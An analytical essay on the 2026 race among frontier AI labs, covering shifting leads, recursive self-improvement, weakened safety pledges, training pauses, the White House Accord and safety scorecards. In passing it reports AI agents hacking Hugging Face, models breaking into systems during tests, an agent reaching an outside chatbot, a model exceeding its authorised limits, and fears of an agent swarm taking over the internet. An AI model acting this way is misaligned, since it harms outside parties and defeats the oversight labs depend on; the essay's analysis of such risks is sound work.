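At least three companies held the lead in released models in less than a year. In late 2025 Grok briefly beat Gemini and ChatGPT on key tests, but Google's Gemini 3.0 and 3.1 soon took the top spots, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. In March 2026 the forecaster Peter Wildeford put Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in a virtual tie, with xAI and Meta about seven months behind, Teslarati reported. By July Anthropic was ahead, and it has since held the lead or shared it with OpenAI.

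A strong position can weaken quickly, as Google's did in 2026. Google had the chips, the data and, at the start of the year, the best test results. By August it had lost several of its leading AI researchers, including its chief scientist, and had suffered setbacks with Gemini, Axios reported.

A lead of several months would give a careful lab time for one substantial pause. But if labs keep overtaking each other, that lab can't count on being ahead when the most dangerous model arrives. The company that reaches AGI first may just be the one that was ahead at the time, with others close behind. In that case, it matters more that all the likely leaders are careful than that one particular lab is.

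The lags between labs are harder to measure than their order. To say that a lab is seven months behind, a forecaster finds the date when the leaders first had a model as good as the lab's best one today, and counts the months since. Wildeford used both test scores and press reports. Another estimate from the same spring put xAI only about three months behind. The estimated lag depends on which tests the forecaster uses, since a lab can be three months behind at puzzles and seven months behind at programming.

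xAI's results in August show the difficulty. If it had stayed seven months behind, Grok 4.6 would have matched the best models of January. Instead, it scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and just below Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. This index combines a model's results on a range of tests into one number. Either xAI had made up most of the gap in five months, or the index missed a weakness. There is some evidence for a weakness, because Musk himself pointed to a ranking in September that put SpaceX third at agentic coding. John Belton, a fund manager, also told Axios that he would not say SpaceX or Meta had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic, and a Meta employee said the company still felt behind.

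A lab's position in programming may matter more in the race to AGI than its average across general tests. Programming is a large part of AI research, so a lab that matches its rivals on general tests but trails them in agentic coding would get less help from its own models in building the next ones.

Narrower tests have problems too. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well an AI completes tasks on a computer's command line, compared with 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra. But Anthropic's model ran at a higher effort setting than OpenAI's. Models often do better when they spend longer on a problem, so the settings may explain some of the 8.5-point difference.

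All these tests compare models that outsiders can use, but a lab does its research with the best model it has. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic both had stronger unreleased models, including some they considered too sensitive to release. Suppose one lab finishes a model in January and tests it until April, while a second lab finishes an equally good model in March and releases it at once. The second lab would appear to be a month ahead, although the first had the capability two months earlier. Public rankings make a lab look slower the longer it tests before release, so a careful leader could easily appear to be second.

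Release dates also depend on governments. Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, then had to restrict access worldwide because of American export controls. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after a review. In the same period, OpenAI held back its newest model at the Trump administration's request. A ranking of the labs made during those weeks would have reflected the timing of government reviews as well as the labs' progress.

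Safeguards complicate the measurements further. NDTV reported that when someone asks Fable 5 for help with a bioweapon or an attack on critical infrastructure, the system switches to the older Claude Opus 4.8. An outsider who tested Fable on such tasks would partly be measuring the older model. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, its model for specialised cybersecurity and biomedical work, only to users it has verified.

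### Whether a lead of weeks could become permanent

The computer scientist Stuart Russell testified at the Musk trial that whichever company develops AGI first "would have a very big advantage" and a growing lead, according to ABC News. If so, the frequent changes of leader so far would be a poor guide to the final outcome, because the first company to develop AGI would stay ahead, possibly through recursive self-improvement.

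An example with invented numbers shows what the prediction depends on. Suppose two labs follow the same path two months apart, and each takes six months to build the first new generation of models. The leader is then a third of a generation ahead.

Suppose each generation halves the time needed for the next one. The leader finishes new generations after 6, 9, 10.5, 11.25 and about 11.6 months. The follower finishes its first after 8 months and its second after 11. When the leader finishes its fifth generation, the follower has built only two, although it is still two months behind.

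If each generation cuts the time for the next by only 10%, then after five generations the next takes about three and a half months, and the two-month lead is worth a little over half a generation. The follower would be using a slightly older model, as followers do today.

The halving could not go on for long, since it would mean an endless number of generations within twelve months. Eventually, researchers would have to wait for chips, experiments or safety tests. People disagree about how many times the speed-up would repeat first. After one halving, the two-month lead equals only two thirds of a generation. After three, a new generation takes about three weeks and the same lead equals 2.7 generations, which might be enough for a leader to stop its rivals from catching up.

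The evidence from 2026 is closer to one halving than to several. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, assessed Anthropic in November and found that its models had improved on benchmark tasks about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with substantial uncertainty. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* reported that METR found no evidence that AI, working entirely on its own, had made highly significant contributions to the most important stages of model training. Anthropic had given six METR employees access to its internal tools and systems but could redact specified confidential information.

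In the example, a single 1.9-fold speed-up would cut the time for a generation from six months to about 3.2, so a two-month lead would be worth 0.63 of a generation instead of 0.33. The lead would be more valuable but still not decisive. The speed-up also may not have come mainly from AI. Anthropic rented far more computing power during that time, and chips, unlike a self-improving model, can't make more of themselves. On the other hand, METR measured a past speed-up, while people who expect a decisive lead predict that the speed-up will repeat once AI can do the rest of the work.

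If Anthropic's timeline for recursive self-improvement and Musk's forecast for SpaceX were both right, the race would be closest in early 2027, just as a small lead became most valuable. The labs would then have the least time for caution, even though the need for it would be greatest. Each forecast also makes the other less likely. If Anthropic's research sped up sharply, SpaceX would need to improve far more than twice as fast as it does now to catch up.

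A lead can also grow through money, even if AI does none of the research. SpaceX rents about 325,000 Nvidia chips to Anthropic under an agreement that began in May 2026 at $1.25 billion a month. The payments are due to rise to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December, according to its prospectus. Google also rents computing from SpaceX. A lab that is behind may make more profit by renting out its chips than by using them, and the leader can then use both companies' hardware for its next model. Nicolas Owens, an analyst at Morningstar, told The New York Times that renting out computing earned SpaceX substantially more than Grok did.

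The rental agreements also give some idea of what SpaceX expects. If its managers were sure the first company to reach AGI would dominate forever, they would have little reason to help the current leader get there. They may doubt a lead would be permanent, or they may need the income, since SpaceX's AI business lost $2.5 billion in the first quarter on revenue of $818 million. SpaceX says it still has enough capacity for its own models.

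After the first three months, it can also end the deal and take the chips back with 90 days' notice, whether because it needs the capacity or has changed its mind. Musk wrote in May that "We might need it back at some point", according to The Standard. In July, when someone on X suggested that he could "kill" Anthropic, he replied that he would never cut the company off in a way that hurt it badly. When a leading lab depends on a rival's data centres, its lead is less secure than its test scores suggest.

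But 90 days is a long time if progress is accelerating quickly. In the example where each generation takes half as long as the last, suppose the follower gave notice in month 9, when the leader had finished two generations. The leader would lose the chips in month 12, after finishing at least five generations. A rival trying to limit a leader in those conditions would have to act before it could be sure the lead was becoming decisive.

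A government could act faster, as the export controls of June 2026 showed. Under an executive order, federal reviews of new models can take up to 30 days, long enough to erase the commercial value of a few weeks' lead. But a review that delays a public release doesn't necessarily stop the lab from using the model for its own research, where this kind of lead would grow.

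## What labs did when rivals were close

When labs are only weeks or months apart, a lab that stops to test a model can be overtaken. Several labs anticipated this and set out in writing how a rival's progress would affect their own precautions. Their actions once rivals were close show how well those rules worked.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would be worked out case by case, but the promise would typically take effect once the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

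In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a promise like OpenAI's to help the leader instead of competing with it could make a race much safer, because a runner-up that prefers to help has almost no enmity. But the leader has to believe the promise, and OpenAI reserved the right to judge which projects were safety-conscious and how close they were. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI later paraphrased the promise as one about "assisting other organizations to advance safety instead of racing with them". This is slightly weaker, since a lab can help with a rival's safety research without helping it finish first.

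The principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 omit the promise to step aside, and Euronews (2026) concluded that the company would no longer do so. Altman, who signed the principles, promised transparency about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he did not explain this omission. A post on his personal blog that month may explain it. He wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution was to share the technology so that nobody had the ring. On that view, stepping aside for one trusted project would create the monopoly OpenAI wanted to prevent. The charter stayed on OpenAI's website, so it is unclear whether the promise still applies.

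By July 2026 Anthropic was ahead on public tests, and leaders of both companies had estimated that AI research would be fully automated by 2028, according to the think tank IFP. OpenAI kept competing. It may not have broken its charter's promise, because automated research is not the charter's definition of AGI, and OpenAI may not regard Anthropic as value-aligned. But the promise can hardly restrain OpenAI if OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions have been met.

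### Rules that loosen when a rival is careless or close

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which dangerous abilities to test for and which safeguards a model needs before release. The April 2025 update, announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

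Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. The best defence of it applies to misuse but not to misalignment. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing the same request. But a runaway system can still do harm even if another company's system is already out of control.

If every lab had such a clause, the least careful lab's safeguards would determine how far the others could relax theirs. Suppose two labs have safeguards rated 8 out of 10, and a third releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 3. The two careful labs could then drop to 4 and still be more protective than the third. OpenAI's condition about overall risk might stop it from going that far, but OpenAI would estimate that risk itself. The requirement to announce any change is more useful, because outsiders could at least see that it had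 happened.

Anthropic made a stricter promise in 2023, to "pause the scaling" of its models or hold back their release if it could build them faster than it could meet its own safety procedures. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer in *The end of voluntary pauses*.

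The reasoning resembles the argument for a careful leader, that a lab that pauses without a lead only lets somebody else finish first. But it also means that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in close races, where the mathematical models predict that labs will cut precautions most. Amodei later wrote that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Unless a few months counts as a significant lead, the policy would seldom have required a pause.

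These two changes are the clearest evidence that competition weakens safety commitments, because the labs' own rules now refer to their rivals. But both labs made their early promises when keeping them would have required little sacrifice, so they may have retreated partly because they later understood the sacrifice better. A lab can also behave better than its policy requires.

### Shorter tests and a disputed team

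Evidence that labs have rushed their testing is thinner. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, shortly after reports that it had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. In its announcement, OpenAI said it was building automated tests to keep up with more frequent model improvements, some of which didn't need a major new training run. It said experts would still do slower "deep dives".

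Shorter reviews are not necessarily worse. A lab that releases four small updates a year may spend as many weeks testing in total as one that releases a single large model, and automated tests can cover more cases per day. But shorter reviews are more likely to miss dangers that testers find only after weeks with the same model. A lab may release updates more often because of competition or because customers like frequent improvements.

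The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, the same month OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The team had assessed catastrophic risks from new models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI disputes the report and maintains that the team still exists. Even if the newspaper was right, disbanding the team would not show that OpenAI stopped the team's work, so the report is weak evidence that the company cut back on safety.

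### How good practices spread

Competition could also improve safety, if labs copy each other's precautions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it was the theory behind founding Anthropic. He says that when job candidates tell him they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

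In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi likes this practice but worries it could mislead other companies. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic might praise a practice that did not affect their decision. Amodei does not name any practice that spread this way, so outsiders cannot check his account.

Some safety documents look alike. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to three companies and quoted their own promises. He cited Anthropic's 2023 pledge, Meta's 2025 promise to stop development if a model reached a critical risk that it could not mitigate, and OpenAI's promise from the same year to "halt further development" until strong safeguards were in place. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, reprinted the letter. The order of these promises is consistent with imitation, but companies facing the same dangers and critics could have arrived at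 similar words separately. Anthropic had already withdrawn its promise by the time Sanders quoted it, so if labs do copy each other, they could also copy a weaker rule.

A more recent case, OpenAI's Model Spec, suggests that two labs can publish similar lists of values without building similar models. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* described this as echoing the written constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude. thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found that the contrast with Anthropic had, if anything, widened. OpenAI still relies on rules, while Anthropic emphasises character, and the revision removed sections that asked models to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI also said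 its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version.

Laws can also lead labs to publish these documents. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice. If several labs publish such frameworks, that may be because they face the same legal requirements.

Amodei writes that a company can pull others upward more forcefully when it leads, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one toward better practices and one toward superintelligence, and considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate. In the entry inequality, d falls when rivals copy good practices and rises when the field speeds up. Amodei believes that Anthropic's record supports his strategy overall,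 but he estimates neither effect.

### Five times that labs held back in 2026

Labs sometimes delay or restrict a release because they are unsure how dangerous a model is. In 2019, OpenAI was nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2. Altman now calls this "a misplaced worry" that led the company to release systems step by step. The 2026 pauses were more expensive because labs stopped training as well as releases.

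| When | Lab | What it held back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks | The Hugging Face hack and a new model's hacking ability |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and riskier training, for several weeks | Break-ins by its own models during tests |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Several security incidents |
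| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own safety tests |
| November | Anthropic | Training of its next frontier model, for at least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic |

OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* attributed the pause to the hack and to OpenAI's finding that its Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. Anthropic described its own August measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

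OpenAI also accepted a lasting increase of about 20% in computing overhead from its new monitoring, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. If this applied to all the company's research and computing power were the only limit on progress, six months of work would take 7.2 months, and a rival without the monitoring would gain about five weeks.

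The September pause followed a series of incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which drew on TechCrunch's coverage. In late November OpenAI wrote about the pause as a past event, which suggests that the work had resumed, but did not clearly state when or under what conditions.

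A pause after an incident is limited evidence that a lab will put safety before speed. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, so regulators, customers and lawyers would have pressed OpenAI to stop. Its decision to drop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and acted before the public could use the model, which is what a safety framework is supposed to make a lab do. But the decision came soon after the incidents, when releasing another model that might exceed its limits would have been especially damaging.

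Anthropic's is the only one of the five delays that a lab has described as a free choice. On 30 November Amodei announced that pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, would start in January instead of November. He said that no specific incident or concern had prompted this and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and said it had fixed over 18,000 security issues. Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it is better at flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on a partisan site.

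Six weeks is a real sacrifice if the next lab is two or three months behind, and a larger one than it would have been a year ago. At the roughly doubled pace that METR estimated, the company gives up about as much progress in six weeks as it would have made in twelve weeks a year ago.

Investors did not seem to punish Anthropic for its caution. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though they had been trading for only eleven days and may have risen for other reasons.

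Incidents still influenced Anthropic's choice indirectly. Amodei had cited the Hugging Face hack in September as one of two reasons for wanting slower progress, and urged every frontier lab to act as if the hack had happened to it.

### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were asking for the ability to slow down later. According to IFP, their case rested on the claims that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that the option to pace it would help. IFP found measurable support for the first claim but thought the other two depended more on qualitative arguments.

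IFP's version of pacing would leave most work unrestricted. The government would identify the kinds of automated research likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. A lab that crossed a threshold would have a reason to move researchers and chips to safety work or useful applications. Progress might still be much faster than it is today.

The signatories disagreed about how bad things were. Drake Thomas of Anthropic gave what he called a very approximate 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse. The letter shows that many people inside the labs want somebody to coordinate a slowdown, and perhaps that they don't expect their employers to slow down enough on their own.

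Commentators disagreed about whether one lab could usefully stop first. Samuel Hammond described the leading labs as feeling locked into a prisoner's dilemma, where each would like everyone to slow down but loses by doing so alone. The researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that this was no longer the case, because the danger had become so great that it was rational for a single lab to stop, and others would then find it easier to follow. thezvi, who quotes both men, was not yet convinced by Irving but was much less sure than two weeks earlier.

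On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down. He cited the hack and recursive self-improvement, which he said was beginning across the industry. He feared that within six to twelve months a badly aligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

Amodei thought that earlier calls for a pause, in 2023, had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about misalignment. He thinks an extra year or two would be valuable now, because current models can already deceive, cheat and hack, and researchers can study how. His plan has three steps:

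- Every lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its training and report incidents.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

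Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman replied that this was a great idea and that "we will do the same". Musk and Hassabis also expressed support. But Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities might reduce misuse, but labs could still use ever stronger private models to build the next ones. IFP warns that a growing gap between a lab's private models and public ones could concentrate power in the company.

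Governments were less willing to slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins".

### The Accord and what came after it

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names Brockman, not Altman, as the signatory for OpenAI. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent committee of directors in charge of the process.

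Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the signatories did not choose a common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore pass their audits under very different standards. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop shared standards, and accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", in the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

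*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the Accord as a single page of voluntary "self-policing". It also covers the Super Intelligence Force, a new federal body that Trump announced on 4 October. The body is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the start of February 2027.

The labs kept releasing new products. International Business Times Australia listed launches by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 7 and 8 October alone. These launches broke no pledges, because the companies had promised evaluators and audits, not fewer products. Anthropic's was also a small, cheap model that did not advance the frontier. Google, by contrast, was releasing frontier models weeks after Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay. Freedom Bunker counted four between mid-October and 18 November, and Google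 said the last ranked first on an index of coding agents.

There has been more progress on the promise about evaluators. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with them, and METR has published findings from inside the company. Altman set no date for his pledge, so it is harder to say whether OpenAI is late.

By then Amodei had concluded that voluntary action would not be enough. His second essay proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would block more capable models when safety had not kept up. It also proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which would require a lab to wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to build later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with an exception for safety work.

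This rule would have little effect at today's pace but a large one if progress became much faster. If a lab needs b days to build a generation and must then wait w days before using it to help build the next, it can complete at most 365/(b + w) generations a year.

| Time to build one generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 20 days | 18 | 11 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
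| 1 day | 365 | 24 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

The bottom row is extreme, but Hammond's straight-line projection of release dates gave roughly one new frontier model a day by January 2027, though he doubted that such a pace would make sense. Even then, a 90-day wait would limit the industry to about four generations a year. The limit is looser in practice because a lab could keep working with its older models during the wait. It could also split a large advance into steps small enough to escape the rule, unless the law carefully defined "significantly more capable".

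A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman published the November essay describing what OpenAI lost by pausing in September. They proposed that labs prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model crosses an agreed level of capability. They argued that common standards would keep a more careful company from falling behind, but did not say how anyone would enforce these standards.

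They would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that labs' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own figures, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from internal code. A lab could therefore become more capable without its rivals noticing, the problem that made restraint fail in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

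### Does coordination protect the leaders?

Some critics called the labs' informal agreement a cartel, a group of competitors who agree to limit production so they all earn more. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that regulating frontier labs lets them write the rules and shut out newcomers, because only they can afford large legal teams. China's *Global Times* accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies". Others suspected that his first essay was marketing for Anthropic's share sale.

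The charge is strongest against rules with a fixed cost. If audits and evaluators cost a hypothetical $200 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.3% of its revenue on them at the latest quarterly rate, while a challenger with $500 million in revenue would spend 40%.

A limit on speed, by contrast, hurts the leader most, because a follower can keep improving until it reaches the same threshold. If the leader must wait 90 days before using its best model for research, a lab three months behind that doesn't have to wait can close much of the gap. The leaders would benefit if the law also stopped followers from approaching the frontier. This gives China a reason to be suspicious, since Amodei wants to cooperate with it on safety while still denying it advanced chips, which would slow China down whether or not it cooperated.

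Antitrust law partly protects the critics, since competitors generally may not agree to hold back production. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Hammond suggests using the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government approve voluntary agreements between companies. He would give the labs narrow exemptions to share safety practices, pay for outside evaluation and coordinate delays. An exemption limited to those purposes would be harder to abuse than a general one.

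Le Pogam also complains that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. This objection is harder to answer. A government that can block any frontier model could favour its friends or demand special versions for itself, and outside audits of the labs would not prevent that.

The marketing explanation fits the September essay better than the November delay. Anthropic completed its share sale before it announced the delay, although it still had a share price to support. A commercial motive would not make the proposals wrong. Rules could both help Anthropic and make AI safer, so the critics have to show that helping Anthropic would make AI less safe.

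### What the labs might have done without rivals

In November 2026 Google and Anthropic faced similar competition, but Google released one frontier model after another while Anthropic postponed training its next one. This is some evidence that competition does not dictate a lab's choices. However, Anthropic had been at or near the front since July and had just raised a record sum, while Google was trying to recover from a bad summer. If their positions had been reversed, Google might have paused and Anthropic might have hurried.

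Nobody can observe how either lab would behave without rivals. OpenAI might have tested GPT-4's successors for longer, or its engineers might have been just as impatient. A monopolist would also face less pressure to match anyone else's good practices.

Outsiders depend heavily on what the labs choose to tell them. They know only from Anthropic that it planned to start training in November, and a delay caused by late chips or unready software would have looked the same as a deliberate one. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission of a similar weakness in Anthropic's long safety reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Labs have more reason to announce restraint than haste, so the public record probably makes them look more careful than they are. Embedded evaluators could correct this if they could see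 the original schedules and publish what they found.

Anthropic's next decision will be more informative than its first. If a rival releases a clearly stronger model before January, Anthropic's own policy will no longer require caution, so extending the delay would be voluntary.

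## How the leading labs compare on safety

Until outside evaluators can work inside every lab, the fairest way to compare labs is to judge them all by one standard. If the labs are about equally careful, which one leads hardly matters for safety, so how much they differ in care is more important than how they rank.

### Grades from a panel of seven

The best-known scorecard comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The newest edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and covers nine companies. The Institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, and seven outside researchers and governance specialists used it to grade the companies. The graders included Stuart Russell, who testified at the Musk trial, and Robert Trager, who co-wrote several of the mathematical models of the race.

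Each reviewer graded the companies in the domains they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The staff averaged these grades within each of six domains and then averaged the domain scores. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
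| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |

Risk assessment covers how labs test their best models for dangerous abilities. Safety frameworks are published rules such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Existential safety covers plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Among the other companies, Alibaba and Z.ai (a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI) each got a D-, while DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

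Most of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes from domains that mainly cover a company's rules, structure and disclosures. Converting the letter grades back into numbers puts Anthropic ahead by 1.0 in governance, 0.6 in information sharing and 0.4 in safety frameworks, which together make up about three quarters of the total gap. The rest is a 0.7 lead in current harms. The two labs have the same letter grades in risk assessment and existential safety, the domains closest to the danger of losing control of an AI.

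Several reviewers on the panel described both companies as racing toward recursive self-improvement, and one called Anthropic's plan for limiting the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate". The Future of Life Institute also relays the criticism that companies promote their products as safer than others when the products differ only marginally on the largest risks.

xAI is much further behind. It trails the top three by at least a full letter grade in every domain, and the panel found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Its published tests included no data on whether its models could do AI research, and none of its procedures linked a dangerous test result to a decision about release.

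Small differences in the overall scores mean little. Suppose four reviewers grade each domain. If one of them raised a company's grade by a full letter in one domain, the company's overall score would rise by 1/24, or about 0.04. That would be enough to move Alibaba (0.87) ahead of Z.ai (0.88), but closing the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI would take nine such changes. The reviewers all worked from the same evidence, though, so a mistake in it could have moved all their grades in the same direction.

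### How much a lab gains by publishing

Ten of the 37 indicators are about sharing information. One is whether the company answered the Institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. A company's grade therefore depends partly on whether it cooperates with the Institute and agrees with it.

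The five companies that answered the survey took the first five places. xAI answered for the previous edition but not for this one, and dropped from fourth to seventh. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it, but answering also supplies evidence that can earn points. Mistral, which did not answer and came last, told AFP that the framework does not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral makes open models, which users can download and modify.

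A company can have a good whistleblowing policy and still suppress dissent. The Institute's staff scored 29 features of each company's policy from 0 to 10, and gave no points where they had no information. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, so the written policies look similar. But Meta had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise the company, and the reviewers marked it down for this and for other cases of suppressing dissent.

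Secrecy limits how well outsiders can compare the labs on safety. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index, says it has to assume that companies' official reports are true, which it calls a significant limitation. It also could not judge how much the labs spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. That protection matters because a careful lab in the lead could lose its head start if its weights were stolen. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) advises business customers to treat the index's grades as a guide to how companies govern themselves, not as proof that a particular model is safe.

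### A scorecard for documents alone

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded only the frameworks that twelve companies had published. They took most of their 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On SaferAI's scale, 0% means that a framework does not mention a practice and 100% means exemplary implementation, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

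Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and that of the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, about one and a half times Anthropic's score.

Some of the criteria would matter in a close race. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" when they discuss pausing development, and several measure risk relative to their competitors. No company scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Without a defined limit, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has broken its promise or interpreted it generously.

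SaferAI had also rated the main American labs in July 2025, giving Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Google came behind Meta, though the Future of Life Institute's panel has placed it well ahead. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, explained that Google did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies. Google's rank therefore depends on how much weight graders give to each.

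Both scorecards rank Anthropic first, but they are not independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's criteria for its safety frameworks domain and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though its own panel chose the grades. Any gap in those criteria would affect both results.

### Who can overrule the chief executive

A careful chief executive may leave, change their mind or turn out to be less careful than people thought. Someone else then needs the power to stop the company.

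| Lab | Who has formal power over its head | What weakens that power |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Directors whom the OpenAI Foundation appoints | The Foundation's wealth is largely in OpenAI's shares |
| Anthropic | A board on which the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven members | Large majorities of shareholders can change the trust's powers |
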